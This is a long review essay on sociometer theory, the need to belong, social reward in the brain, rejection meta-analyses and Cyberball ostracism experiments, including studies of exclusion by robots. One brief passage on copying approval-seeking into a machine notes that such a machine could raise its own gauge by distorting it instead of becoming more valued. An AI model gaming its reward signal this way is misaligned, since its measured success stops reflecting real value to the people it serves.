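# Sociometer theory and the neuroscience of social reward

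## The need to belong, and how reward is measured in the brain

In the 1990s, the psychologist Mark Leary and colleagues proposed sociometer theory, which describes self-esteem as a gauge that rises and falls with how much people sense that others value them. The neuroscience of social reward is a neighbouring field that relies heavily on brain scanning. Its researchers look for the brain activity that accompanies praise, acceptance and rejection, and compare it with the brain's response to food, money or physical pain.

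Both fields assume that people want acceptance from others. Many earlier psychologists, including Freud and Maslow, had said so, mostly without testing it. In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) stated this as a hypothesis, set out conditions it would have to meet, and reviewed the published evidence.

### The hypothesis and its tests

Baumeister and Leary proposed that people have a pervasive drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive and significant relationships. To satisfy it, people need frequent contact with the same few others, pleasant or at least mostly free of conflict, and they need to believe that the bond is stable and that the other person cares about their welfare. Chatting with strangers should therefore not be enough, and neither should having a spouse who is away at sea.

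The need to belong is a need for relationships, and approval matters only as a precondition for forming and keeping them. Because experimenters can't provide a friendship but can give a compliment or a good rating in seconds, this distinction is easy to lose in the laboratory.

Baumeister and Leary asked nine things of any motive before they would call it fundamental:

1. It produces effects in almost any setting, without special encouragement.
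2. It has emotional consequences.
3. It steers what people think about.
4. Thwarting it does harm beyond passing distress, for instance to health.
5. It sets off efforts to satisfy it, which slacken once a person has enough (satiation) and which can settle on a substitute.
6. It is universal.
7. It does not derive from some other motive.
8. It affects many kinds of behaviour.
9. It helps to explain patterns outside psychology, such as historical or economic ones.

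They also wrote that it would count against the hypothesis if many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation, or if many people showed no reaction when their relationships were about to change.

The best-controlled evidence for the need to belong shows that bonds form easily. In the Robbers Cave study, Muzafer Sherif and colleagues randomly sorted boys who had never met into groups, and strong loyalties soon followed. To find out what makes people favour their own group, Henri Tajfel and colleagues started with a division so trivial that they expected no favouritism. They planned to add ingredients until some appeared, but people favoured their own group from the start. Other researchers later got the same result when they assigned groups by lottery, so people were not simply favouring those they thought were similar to themselves. Still, giving slightly more to one's own group in an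 experiment is very different from wanting a lasting, caring relationship.

Baumeister and Leary had to rely largely on correlations for evidence that a lack of belonging harms people. Divorced people entered mental hospitals at at least three times, and perhaps as much as 22 times, the rate of married people. But illness may also end marriages, and Baumeister and Leary acknowledged that it may make partners harder to find. Some studies provided stronger evidence, including one that found married cancer patients survived better than single ones even after the researchers adjusted for the timing of diagnosis, the likelihood of treatment and smoking. The claim that people need both contact and a bond has less support. Commuting couples and the wives of submariners do suffer from a lack of contact, but Baumeister and Leary found no rigorous evidence on people who have plenty of contact and no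 bond.

The satiation experiments bear most directly on approval. Gewirtz and Baer (1958) found that praising children during a task improved their performance. Praise worked better on children who had just spent a short time alone, and stopped working on children who had just come from an interview in which they received admiration for whatever they said about themselves. A 1970 review by Eisenberger found that the results replicated well, and that depriving children of approval or giving them a lot of it didn't change their response to non-social rewards. This pattern looks like an appetite for approval, but the effect of excess approval may have a more mundane explanation, which is that children who are praised for everything learn that praise in that setting means nothing.

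The seventh test is that the need does not derive from another motive. Baumeister and Leary judged this probably the least well supported part of their theory, since it is hard to collect data showing that one motive does not come from another. They called an innate need to belong "plausible (but unproven)" but still concluded that the evidence was enough to confirm the hypothesis. That conclusion seems too strong. The desire for money would pass several of the other tests, yet hardly anyone would call it innate. People think about money constantly, feel strongly about it and fall ill when they lack it, and it has shaped a good deal of history.

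### What changed by 2022

Leary returned to the hypothesis with the psychologist Shira Gabriel in *The relentless pursuit of acceptance and belonging* (Leary and Gabriel, 2022), which keeps its core but loosens several parts. They think the name "need to belong" was imprecise, because people belong to clubs and teams but do not "belong" to a best friend, and most of the research concerns acceptance by individuals as much as membership in groups. They also concede that people sometimes seek acceptance for reasons unrelated to this need, such as when they join a business association to find customers.

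A larger doubt is whether the need to belong is one motive or several. Kirkpatrick and Ellis (2001) distinguished five kinds of connection: with a community or nation, with partners in a joint task, with mates, with kin and with friends. People are accepted on different grounds in each, and evolution might have produced a separate mechanism for each. But Leary and Gabriel point out that selfish or untrustworthy people do badly in all five, that rejection feels much the same whoever does the rejecting, and that one kind of relationship can partly substitute for another. They leave the question open, and also whether people mostly pursue acceptance or mostly avoid rejection. The second question affects whether a model of the motive should treat acceptance as a reward or rejection as a punishment.

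Leary and Gabriel's most useful refinement is "relational value", the degree to which others value having a relationship with us. People feel accepted when it is as high as they want, and rejected when it falls short. Leary and Gabriel separate it from usefulness by asking whether others would value the relationship as much if the person lost the money, skill or contacts that those others need. On this view, being liked is generally a route to acceptance, not the final goal. So "the desire for approval" could mean a wish for signs of liking or a wish for the standing that those signs indicate, and a person can get one without the other, as with flattery.

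This is a friendly assessment, since Leary helped to write the original paper and Gabriel (2021), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Baumeister and Leary's Seminal Paper*, had already predicted that psychologists would come to see the need to belong as the underlying theory of social psychology. A sceptic would worry about the same breadth that impresses the theory's supporters. Leary and Gabriel use the wish for acceptance to explain why people show off their competence and why they hide it, and why they fit in and why they stand out. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they make it hard to name a behaviour that the motive could not explain.

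### Primary and learned rewards

The seventh test corresponds to the distinction between primary and learned rewards in the study of learning. A primary reward is innately rewarding, like food to a hungry animal. A learned (or secondary) reward starts out neutral and gains its value by predicting other rewards. Money is the standard human example. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025) describes a study in which rats saw a visual cue before they got sugar water, until the cue alone made them salivate.

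Researchers disagree about whether approval is a primary or a learned reward, even when it is as basic as a smile. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023), suggests that there may be about 100 primary reinforcers, each with its own genetic basis, and the table in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) lists a smile among them. Matyjek, Meliss and colleagues (2020), in *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards*, also count a smile as primary but a Facebook thumbs-up as learned. *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2021) instead classes happy faces, like money, as abstract or secondary rewards.

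How to copy the desire for approval, say into a machine, depends on whether approval is a primary reward or only a learned sign of food and safety. If it is only a learned sign, there is no separate drive to copy. The builder would supply the underlying rewards and arrange for approval to predict them, so that the machine learns to value approval. If approval is a primary reward, the builder has to find out what triggers it in people and specify those triggers. Approval may also be a mix of the two, with a few innate triggers, perhaps touch or a smiling face, and learned pleasures built on them, such as the pleasure of a good review or a stranger's "like".

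Some evidence suggests that social reward has an innate component. Baumeister and Leary cite work by Jaak Panksepp and colleagues that ties social bonding, and the grief of losing a bond, to the brain's own opioids, which suggests that company is more than a signal of other goods. According to *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* (2023), procedures that devalue a reward lower people's motivation for food but not for money. In the experiments with children, approval behaved more like food. If approval stood in for food, hungry people might be expected to prize it more, but *Hungry for compliments?* (2023) found no association between levels of ghrelin, a hunger hormone, and responses to social rewards. This evidence is not decisive, because earlier studies of ghrelin in rodents and people had pointed the other way, and approval could be a learned sign of safety,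 or of several goods at once, without any link to hunger.

### Prediction error

A simple rule describes how a learned reward could get its value:

V(new) = V + learning rate × (outcome − V)

V is the reward a person or animal expects. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much each error changes the expectation.

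Someone who is unsure what a new colleague thinks of her might start with an expectation of V = 0.5, where approval counts as 1 and its absence as 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, she changes V by a tenth of each error. The first approval produces an error of 0.5 and raises V to 0.55. The second produces a smaller error, 0.45, and raises V to 0.595. After ten approvals in a row, V is about 0.83, so an eleventh would produce an error of only 0.17. Silence would now produce an error of −0.83, compared with −0.5 at the start. If pleasure depends on the error rather than the outcome, steady approval soon becomes less pleasing, and its absence hurts most in people who have come to expect it.

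The rule also treats the two kinds of reward differently. A primary reward enters as the outcome and needs no learning, while a learned reward has only V, the value it has gained by predicting an outcome. When sugar water follows a cue, the cue's V rises towards the value of the sugar, and when the sugar stops coming, V falls back towards zero. If approval were rewarding only as a sign of food and safety, its value should fade in the same way for people who kept receiving it without getting either. This is hard to test cleanly in everyday life, because approval and material help tend to arrive together.

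### What a brain scan compares

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of neurons itself. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood than it uses, and the scanner can detect this because oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood differ slightly in their magnetic properties. The response is slow, peaking around five seconds after the event. The image is made up of cubes called voxels, which are typically a few millimetres wide and each cover a vast number of neurons.

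The signal from a voxel means little by itself, so researchers compare conditions. Suppose 30 people read compliments and neutral remarks in mixed order in the scanner. For every voxel in each person, the researchers estimate the response to compliments and subtract the response to neutral remarks. They then test whether the average difference across the 30 people is larger than chance would produce, using a stricter threshold than usual because they test tens of thousands of voxels. A report that praise "activated" a region usually refers to this kind of difference. Researchers can also use a rule like the one above to calculate the prediction error on each trial, then look for voxels whose signal rises and falls with that error.

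Four regions come up again and again in this work:

- The **ventral striatum** lies deep in each hemisphere, well beneath the cortex and towards the front. It includes the nucleus accumbens, and its activity follows rewards and prediction errors.
- The **ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC)** is the lower part of the inner surface of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead and above the eye sockets. Researchers link it to valuing things and to judging oneself.
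- The **dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC)** is also on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, above the front part of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres.
- The **ventral anterior cingulate cortex (vACC)** continues around the front bend of that band and underneath it. It borders the vmPFC, and researchers do not all draw the line in the same place.

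Subtracting brain activity in one condition from activity in another isolates a single factor only if nothing else differs between the conditions. Matyjek and colleagues show that studies of social reward rarely meet this requirement. Many compare seeing a smiling face with winning money. The smile is intangible, immediate and brief, whereas the money is tangible, lasting and received after the scan. A picture of a coin on the screen may therefore produce anticipation when the researchers meant to measure the response to receiving a reward. Any of these differences could explain a difference in brain activity. Matyjek and colleagues suggest comparing rewards that are more alike, such as smiles and pleasant smells.

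Even a clean comparison shows only that activity goes along with a condition. To show that a region is necessary for an experience, researchers have to study injuries to it or interfere with it directly. The comparison also can't identify the experience, so concluding that someone felt pleasure because a "reward region" was active is a reverse inference. Studies of loneliness show how open to interpretation such activity is. *On the relationship between the social brain, social connectedness, and wellbeing* (Kim and Sul, 2023) describes one study in which lonelier people had weaker ventral striatum responses to pleasant social pictures, which the researchers took to mean that they found the pictures less rewarding. In another, lonelier people had stronger responses to the faces of people close to them, which the researchers interpreted as a possible longing to reconnect. A later study of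 younger and older adults failed to replicate the loneliness effects.

According to Kim and Sul's review, acceptance and other welcome social outcomes consistently engage the ventral striatum, vmPFC and vACC. *Seven computations of the social brain* (2021) reports that the ventral striatum also responds when someone takes one's advice. But money, which is clearly a learned reward, engages the ventral striatum too, so activity there doesn't show whether approval is an innate reward, a learned one or a mixture. Matyjek and colleagues cite evidence that activity around the hypothalamus is specific to primary rewards and activity in the posterior cingulate cortex is specific to learned ones. However, comparing chocolate with money has much the same problem as comparing smiles with money, because the two differ in more than whether their value is innate.

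## Leary's five studies: does self-esteem track acceptance?

People who need relationships also need a way to tell how those relationships are going. Early humans who lost their group's goodwill were less likely to survive and have children, so they would have benefited from a warning before the group expelled them. Leary and colleagues proposed that self-esteem evolved to provide that warning.

### How the gauge is supposed to work

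*Making Sense of Self-Esteem* (Leary, 1999) describes the sociometer as a mechanism that continuously monitors cues to relational value and is particularly sensitive to drops. When the cues suggest that others value a relationship less than they did, the person feels worse about herself, attends to the threat, and is motivated to deal with it. For example, a woman whose friend cancels dinner for the third time may feel a little worse about herself, wonder what she did wrong, and send a warm message the next day. Her bad feeling is the sociometer's output, which is supposed to prompt repairs like the message.

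State self-esteem is the sociometer's current reading. Trait self-esteem is its reading when there are no new signs of acceptance or rejection, and reflects a person's general sense that others value and accept them.

Leary thinks people want acceptance, and that self-esteem only measures it, much as drivers want fuel in the tank and not a needle that points to "full". Many psychologists, going back to William James in 1890, had assumed that people simply want to feel good about themselves. In Leary's view, people who protect their self-esteem are usually doing things they expect will make others value them more. He points out that events affect self-esteem much more when other people know about them, which would be odd if self-esteem were a private judgement. Programmes designed to raise self-esteem also tend to teach social skills and self-control, so their benefits could come from greater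 acceptance, real or perceived.

Anyone copying the motive into a machine would have to respect this distinction, because a machine rewarded for a high reading on its own gauge could do just as well by distorting the gauge as by becoming more valued. People sometimes do something similar, for instance by seeking out flatterers, but that defeats the purpose of the gauge.

Leary also writes that no direct evidence shows that self-esteem affects thought, emotion or behaviour. On this account, low self-esteem accompanies depression, loneliness and substance abuse because a history of rejection leads to all of them. This seems to conflict with the theory's claim that a drop in self-esteem draws attention to a threat and motivates a response, which would make it a cause of behaviour. Leary could reply that the sociometer produces both the feeling and the response, without one causing the other,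 but then it is hard to see what the feeling is for.

### The five studies

Leary, Tambor, Terdal and Downs published five tests of the theory in 1995. In the first, participants judged how various events would make them feel about themselves, and whether the same events would lead other people to accept or reject them. The two sets of judgements followed the same pattern. The theory predicts this, but a shared moral upbringing would produce it too. Someone who thinks cheating is wrong will expect to feel bad after cheating and expect others to disapprove.

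In the second study, the more included people had felt in a real social situation, the better they had felt about themselves, and the correlation was high. The direction of causation is unclear here, since people who already feel bad about themselves may be quick to conclude that others are leaving them out.

The third and fourth studies were experiments and provide the main evidence. In the third, people exchanged information about themselves and then learned that they would work either with a group or alone. Some believed the other members' preferences had decided this, and others believed it was chance. In both experiments, exclusion lowered self-esteem when people attributed it to something about themselves, but not when they thought it was random. Self-presentation, the wish to make a particular impression when answering, did not explain the effect.

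The random condition is a clever control because everyone who had to work alone lost the same company and shared task. Those losses therefore can't explain why only some of them felt worse about themselves. They differed in what working alone implied about the other members' opinion of them. Cyberball experiments fit this explanation less well, because people react badly even to exclusion by a computer. Being passed over by a group also implies that one is less competent or lower in rank, and Leary's experiments do not separate those implications from a lack of acceptance.

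In the fifth study, which returned to questionnaires, people who generally felt included had higher trait self-esteem. The study had 220 participants, and Blackhart, Nelson and colleagues (2009) recorded an effect size equivalent to a correlation of about 0.53 in *Rejection Elicits Emotional Reactions but Neither Causes Immediate Distress nor Lowers Self-Esteem*. That is large for this kind of research, although participants reported both their own inclusion and their own self-esteem.

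Random exclusion leaves someone out without any sign that others think little of her. It would also be useful to test the reverse case, in which someone is included but not valued. A family may invite a cousin whom nobody likes, and the theory predicts that her self-esteem will suffer if she realises it. In *The need to belong, the sociometer, and the pursuit of relational value*, Leary (2021) included an attempt to distinguish exclusion from low relational value among three old, unpublished projects that had needed follow-up work. So about 25 years after the original studies, there was still no settled test of this distinction, one of the theory's central ones.

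### Does rejection lower self-esteem?

By 2009, two teams had pooled experiments on rejection and reached opposite main conclusions. In *On Being Rejected*, Gerber and Wheeler pooled 88 studies and concluded that rejection lowers self-esteem by 0.70 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. Blackhart and colleagues pooled 192 studies and concluded that rejection in the laboratory does not lower self-esteem.

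Most of the disagreement probably comes down to the comparison group. An experiment that compares rejected people only with accepted people can show a gap between them, but can't show whether rejection lowered self-esteem or acceptance raised it. For that it needs a neutral group whose members receive no verdict. Blackhart and colleagues separated the comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in self-esteem | Number of comparisons |
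|---|---|---|
| Accepted people above rejected people | 0.32 | 43 |
| People told to reject others above rejected people | 0.30 | 6 |
| Neutral controls above rejected people | 0.03 | 15 |
| People with a bad but non-social experience above rejected people | 0.00 | 5 |
| Accepted people above neutral controls | 0.27 | 8 |

The differences are in units of Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation that is almost identical to an ordinary correlation at this size. Nearly all of the gap in self-esteem between accepted and rejected people comes from a rise after acceptance.

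Across all comparisons, Blackhart and colleagues found an average difference of 0.30, which corresponds to about 0.6 standard deviations if the groups are of equal size. That is not far from Gerber and Wheeler's 0.70. If most of the experiments in the smaller review also compared rejected people with accepted people, the two sets of data barely conflict, and "rejection lowers self-esteem" is a misleading description of both.

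The argument at the time was mostly about mood rather than self-esteem. Baumeister, DeWall and Vohs (2009), in *Social Rejection, Control, Numbness, and Emotion*, accused Gerber and Wheeler of leaving out null results. From one paper with six experiments, for example, Gerber and Wheeler had used the three that found an effect on emotion and omitted the three that didn't. The charge is serious, but it does not directly undermine the figure for self-esteem. Baumeister and colleagues also suggested that the omissions might have been unintentional. Journals often leave out the averages for null results to save space, and a reviewer who uses only published averages will miss those results. The same practice could inflate an estimate for self-esteem.

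Baumeister was also a member of the Blackhart team. Experiments from his laboratory produced an average effect on self-esteem of −0.05, compared with 0.44 in Leary's, 0.44 in those of Kipling Williams, who studies ostracism, and 0.27 in those of independent researchers. Blackhart and colleagues attributed this difference to method. Baumeister's group often told people that they were likely to end up alone in later life, and was more likely than other groups to include neutral controls. But when Blackhart and colleagues tested whether differences in method explained the gap, they found no evidence that they did, perhaps because the subgroups were so small. The finding of no drop therefore rests on 15 comparisons that probably overrepresent one laboratory and one unusual kind of rejection.

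How people learn of a rejection seems to matter. The effect on self-esteem was 0.37 when the news came from the person who rejected them and 0.14 when it came from the experimenter. It was largest, at 0.73, when people relived a past rejection, although only three studies used this method and none of them had a neutral group.

Even with these doubts, the pattern is a problem for sociometer theory's claim that the gauge is most sensitive to falls. The problem is sharper if self-esteem follows prediction errors. Suppose people expect strangers to be fairly friendly, say 0.8 on a scale where acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Acceptance then gives an error of 0.2 and rejection an error of −0.8, so rejection should lower self-esteem about four times as much as acceptance raises it. The pooled data show almost the reverse.

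Blackhart and colleagues suggest that people defend their self-esteem effectively by accepting good news and explaining away the bad, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this. Rejected people were in a worse mood than neutral controls, so they were not indifferent, but their mood was on average still slightly pleasant. If defences routinely block bad news, however, self-esteem is a poor warning of rejection. The theory also becomes difficult to refute if it allows self-esteem either to fall after rejection or to stay the same because of defences.

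A better repair is to suppose that self-esteem reflects a person's general prospects of acceptance. Being picked by a stranger in an experiment doesn't bring anyone a lasting friend, so the rise in self-esteem is easier to understand if people treat the choice as evidence that others will like them too. Repeated rejection might then lower self-esteem a good deal, even if one rejection did little. Leary's account of trait self-esteem is already close to this, but in his theory state self-esteem was supposed to respond to how much others value us now.

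### What people do after a drop

The sociometer is useful only if its readings lead people to protect their relationships. Gerber and Wheeler found friendly behaviour after rejection, but only on measures that gave people no chance to regain control. When belonging and control conflicted, rejected people tended to behave antisocially. This suggests that a second motive, the need for control, can override the wish to be accepted.

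However, Baumeister and colleagues had good reason to distrust Gerber and Wheeler's definition of control, which counted sitting still as exerting control but didn't count getting up to collect spilled pencils. Baumeister and colleagues pointed instead to experiments in which excluded people became less helpful, apparently because they were emotionally numb and felt less empathy.

Neither side showed that a fall in self-esteem makes people repair their relationships. Leary and Gabriel acknowledge that people who feel undervalued may seek acceptance, attack those who rejected them, or keep their distance. People may also turn to symbolic ways of feeling accepted. Self-esteem could act as a gauge in all of these cases, but its level alone would not predict which response a person will choose.

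### Relationships and self-esteem over time

Outside the laboratory, people who face chronic rejection do have lower self-esteem. Blackhart and colleagues found an association of 0.29 across 28 sets of results. But low self-esteem may put other people off or lead a person to misread them, and self-verification research suggests that people with low self-esteem may withdraw from partners who think well of them.

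Surveying the same people more than once gives slightly better evidence of how relationships and self-esteem affect each other. *The Link between Self-Esteem and Social Relationships* (Harris and Orth, 2020) combined studies of this kind. Among people with the same initial self-esteem, those whose relationships were one standard deviation better had self-esteem 0.08 standard deviations higher at a later survey (48 samples, 46,231 people). The effect of self-esteem on later relationships, adjusted for how good those relationships were initially, was also 0.08 (35 samples, 21,995 people). Harris and Orth concluded that the two reinforce each other throughout life.

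This would support the theory's claim that acceptance shapes self-esteem, while casting doubt on Leary's suggestion that self-esteem itself does nothing. But the effect of self-esteem on relationships was stronger when people described their own relationships than when someone else did, so some of it may be a change in perception. The evidence that acceptance affects self-esteem has a similar problem. In one study of schoolchildren that Harris and Orth discuss, acceptance as reported by the children themselves or their teachers predicted rising self-esteem, but the average liking ratings given by their classmates did not. Leary could say that self-esteem can only respond to the cues a child receives, but that would still make it a rather poor gauge of what classmates actually think.

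Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic statistical objection in *Unmasking artifactual links*. They argue that the method produces spurious effects because adjusting for a first measurement does not fully adjust for what it is meant to measure. If two people have the same self-esteem score but one has much better relationships, that person probably has somewhat higher true self-esteem and happened to score low that day, since self-esteem and good relationships go together. That person's score will tend to rise towards its true level at the next survey, and the analysis will count that rise as an effect of better relationships.

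This error can be as large as the reported effect. Suppose that true self-esteem never changes, that it correlates at 0.4 with relationship quality, and that 80% of the variation in self-esteem scores reflects real differences while the rest is random error. To keep things simple, suppose also that the measure of relationships is perfect. The observed correlation between the two is then r = 0.4 × √0.8, or about 0.36. The apparent effect of relationships on later self-esteem is

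(r − 0.8r) / (1 − r²) ≈ 0.08

The result in this example matches the one from the pooled studies, even though the example contains no causal effects. An effect of 0.08 is therefore very weak evidence for a causal link. But the example does not prove that the real figure is an artefact, and Sorjonen and colleagues go too far if they take it to rule out a causal link. The experiments remain the better evidence that acceptance affects self-esteem, though they show this only over minutes.

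### Other things self-esteem might track

According to terror management theory, self-esteem protects people from the terror of their own death. Exile once often led to death, so Blackhart and colleagues reasoned that rejection might remind people of death and cause a defensive rise in self-esteem. They found no change. However, they also noted that a snub in a laboratory may have nothing to do with mortality, in which case the theory predicts no change. Neither reading of the theory obviously explains why acceptance by strangers raises self-esteem. Leary, who is not a neutral judge, thinks experiments support parts of the theory but not the claim that self-esteem exists specifically to hold off the fear of death.

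Kirkpatrick and Ellis's argument for several kinds of belonging raises another objection, that one gauge would be too crude. A man with a single low reading would know he had a problem, but not whether to practise his passing for the team or answer his friends' messages. *An Evolutionary-Psychological Interpretation of Self-Esteem*, a thesis, tested this idea by adding new conditions to two of the 1995 studies. The effect of exclusion on self-esteem depended on characteristics of both the excluded person and the rejecter.

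Blackhart and colleagues, by contrast, found that the relationship with the rejecter made no significant difference to self-esteem. This is weak evidence for a single gauge, because the rejecters in laboratory studies are usually strangers. The two views may also be compatible, since people could keep separate estimates of their standing as a friend, a colleague and a partner, and still have an overall feeling about themselves based on those estimates.

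Hierometer theory, which Nikhila Mahadevan and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a closer rival because it also treats self-esteem as a gauge. In their view, self-esteem tracks status, meaning a person's rank in the eyes of others, and adjusts assertiveness so that people compete when they are likely to win and hold back when they are not. Jerome Barkow proposed an older version in 1980 that linked self-esteem to dominance. Sociometer theory predicts that a drop in self-esteem will make people try to win others over, whereas hierometer theory predicts that it will make them back down.

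Much of the evidence for the sociometer also fits the theory that self-esteem tracks status. Being chosen as a work partner gives someone both acceptance and status, and the competence and good looks that go with high self-esteem can bring either. To separate the theories, researchers need people who have one without the other, such as a surgeon whom colleagues admire but avoid, or a popular junior whom nobody consults. Mahadevan, Aiden Gregg and Constantine Sedikides later ran experiments that varied status and inclusion independently. Higher status and greater inclusion each raised self-esteem, but only higher status raised narcissism. Leary could answer that status gives others a reason to value a relationship with someone, which would make it another input to the sociometer. Testing that would require raising someone's status without making others want that person's company more.

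## Cyberball: exclusion by computers, strangers and despised groups

Leary and colleagues found in 1995 that exclusion lowered self-esteem only when people thought it reflected something about them. But experiments with Cyberball, a computer ball-tossing game, suggest that people react to exclusion much less selectively. They feel worse after a few minutes without the ball, even when the other players are strangers, supporters of a group they despise, or a computer program.

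### The game and the questionnaire

Kipling Williams first studied ostracism (ignoring and excluding someone) with a real ball. *Ostracism* (Williams, 2007) describes a waiting room with one participant and two actors. One actor notices a ball and starts a game of catch. After a few throws, the actors stop throwing to the participant or even looking at them, and happily keep playing for about four minutes. According to Williams's web page *Cyberball*, two students, Christopher Cheung and Wilma Choi, developed the computer version for their honours theses. It needs no actors and is meant to be less upsetting.

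A typical session goes like this:

1. The researchers tell the participant that the study is about mental visualisation, and that she will warm up by playing catch over the internet with two other people. They say it doesn't matter who throws or catches, as long as she pictures the players and the setting.
2. The screen shows three players. When the ball reaches the participant, she chooses which of the others to throw it to. Both of the others are part of the program.
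3. Included participants get about a third of the throws. Ostracised participants get one or two near the start and then none.
4. The game ends after 30 to 50 throws, usually within five minutes, and the participant fills in a questionnaire.

Williams holds that ostracism threatens four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control, and meaningful existence, which is roughly the sense that one's presence matters. The questionnaire provided by Empirisoft, the software company that hosts the game, has five statements for each need. People rate from 1 to 5 how far they felt, for example, like an outsider, good about themselves, invisible, or powerful. One version covers feelings during the game and the other covers feelings at the time of answering. Researchers often combine the four needs into one score, and Williams sees little reason to separate them because they usually rise and fall together.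 This makes it harder to study self-esteem in particular.

Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion* describes an early study in which 1,486 people from 62 countries played online, and those left out reported lower levels of all four needs. Williams reports that people felt better the more throws they got. Those who got only two throws felt worst, followed by those who got a sixth of the throws, those who got a fair share, and those who got more than their share.

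Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues (2015), in *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, pooled 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants. On the first measure after the game, ostracised people scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included people. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 91% of included people were better off than the average ostracised person. By the last measure, on average about five minutes after the game, the difference had shrunk to 0.76. In 19 studies that used the most typical version of the game and asked about needs straight away, the difference was 2.05.

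These effects are very large for social psychology, but they vary a great deal between studies. Based on the spread Hartgerink and colleagues estimated, the true effect in a new study could plausibly range from 3.2 standard deviations worse to 0.5 better. Age, sex, country and the length of the game explained little of this variation, although most participants were young Western adults. The comparison also has no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from the pleasure of joining in.

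### Exclusion that should not hurt

Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to find a form of ostracism too trivial to bother anyone. They convinced some participants that they were playing against a computer, but exclusion had an effect comparable to exclusion by people. Williams reports that believing the other players were people following a script also made no difference to participants' distress.

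The experiments were small, however. Hartgerink and colleagues list one with 62 people, in which the effects of human and computer players differed by only 0.11 standard deviations. But with about 15 people in each of four groups, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 1.1 standard deviations in either direction. If exclusion by a computer had only half the effect of exclusion by people, the experiment would probably have missed the difference.

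Karen Gonsalkorale and Williams (2007) told participants that the other players shared their politics, supported a rival party, or leaned towards the Australian Ku Klux Klan. Exclusion was no less distressing when it came from Klan sympathisers. But it made participants think worse of the other players' group only when that group was the Klan.

Fayant, Muller and colleagues (2014) repeated this experiment in *Is Ostracism by a Despised Outgroup Really Hurtful?* and added a more direct measure of hurt, in case the usual questionnaire had hidden a difference. They found no significant reduction in hurt when the Klan did the excluding, and neither did a small meta-analysis that included the original data. This is good evidence that exclusion by the Klan still hurts, though not that it hurts as much as exclusion by other groups. People may also care less about the Klan's opinion but find it more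 insulting that even the Klan won't play with them, and these two effects may cancel out.

The excluder's identity also seems to matter surprisingly little when the excluder is someone close. Böckler, Rennert and Raettig (2021), in *Stranger, Lover, Friend?*, had people play with a stranger and either a friend or their romantic partner. They concluded that the pain of rejection did not depend on the relationship. Sociometer theory seems to predict that a partner's snub would hurt more, since that relationship is worth more. But a partner's behaviour in a ball game adds little to years of other evidence about the relationship.

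Participants also felt bad when being ostracised left them with more money than being included. Ilja van Beest and Williams (2006) deducted 50 cents for every throw a participant received. In the two experiments that Hartgerink and colleagues include, this deduction changed the effect of ostracism by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

The closest thing to an exception is *Cyberbomb* (Van Beest, Williams and van Dijk, 2011), in which the researchers replaced the ball with a bomb for some of the 87 participants and told them it could explode at any moment and kill the player holding it. On a seven-point scale of need satisfaction, ostracised players scored 2.34 points lower than included players in the ball game and 1.61 points lower in the bomb game. For mood, the gaps were 1.87 and 0.84. The bomb therefore reduced the effect of ostracism on needs by about a third and on mood by more than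 half.

Van Beest and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that people detect a threat to survival as quickly as they detect ostracism, but need some thought to realise that exclusion saves money or that the Klan's opinion is worthless. Alternatively, context may always make some difference, and only the bomb's effect was large enough for a small experiment to detect.

### Robots and AI agents

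Participants who know they are playing against a program still see icons that stand for players. *Excluded by Robots* (Erel, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) went further, using two robots that looked nothing like people. One resembled a desk lamp and the other was a ball that rolled on a dome. The robots turned towards whoever had the game ball, which was moved by a magnet under the table. The 36 participants received about 10%, 33% or 75% of 39 throws.

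People whom the robots left out reported less belonging, control and meaningful existence than people who got a third of the throws, but their self-esteem was not significantly lower. People who got 75% of the throws reported higher self-esteem than both groups. With 12 people in each group, a moderate drop could easily have gone unnoticed, but the pattern resembles the one Blackhart and colleagues found in their pooled data, where acceptance raised self-esteem and rejection barely lowered it. In an earlier experiment that Erel and colleagues describe, people did report lower self-esteem after a robot told them it didn't want to play Connect 4 with them again.

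Newer work has moved from ball games to conversation. *Beyond Attention* (2025) concerns the point at which a robot's measurable neglect of someone makes that person feel excluded. It cites a conversational game between robots and teenagers and a study of verbal ostracism by robotic co-workers. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, cites a Cyberball experiment which found that people mindlessly treat virtual AI agents as social beings, and that young people do so less. This is only indirect evidence about how exclusion by an AI agent feels. But if the age difference is real, familiarity with machines may weaken the response, which would be surprising if the response were a fixed reflex.

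### A crude alarm, then reflection

Williams explains these results with his temporal need-threat model. In the first, reflexive stage, people quickly feel pain at any sign of exclusion, whoever is responsible. In the reflective stage, they consider who excluded them and why, and try to restore whichever needs were most threatened. If ostracism continues for months or years, they reach a stage of resignation, with helplessness and depression. The evidence for this last stage comes mainly from interviews, since experimenters cannot ethically ostracise anyone for years.

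The reflexive stage is crude, on this view, because mistakes in one direction were much more costly than mistakes in the other. Our ancestors lost a little peace of mind if they wrongly suspected exclusion, but could die if they overlooked it. Suppose p is the probability that exclusion is really happening, M is the cost of missing it and F is the cost of a false alarm. An alarm is worthwhile whenever

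p × M > (1 − p) × F

If M is 100 times as large as F, the alarm should go off as soon as p exceeds about 1%. Such a system would produce many false alarms, and distress at a computer's behaviour could be one of them.

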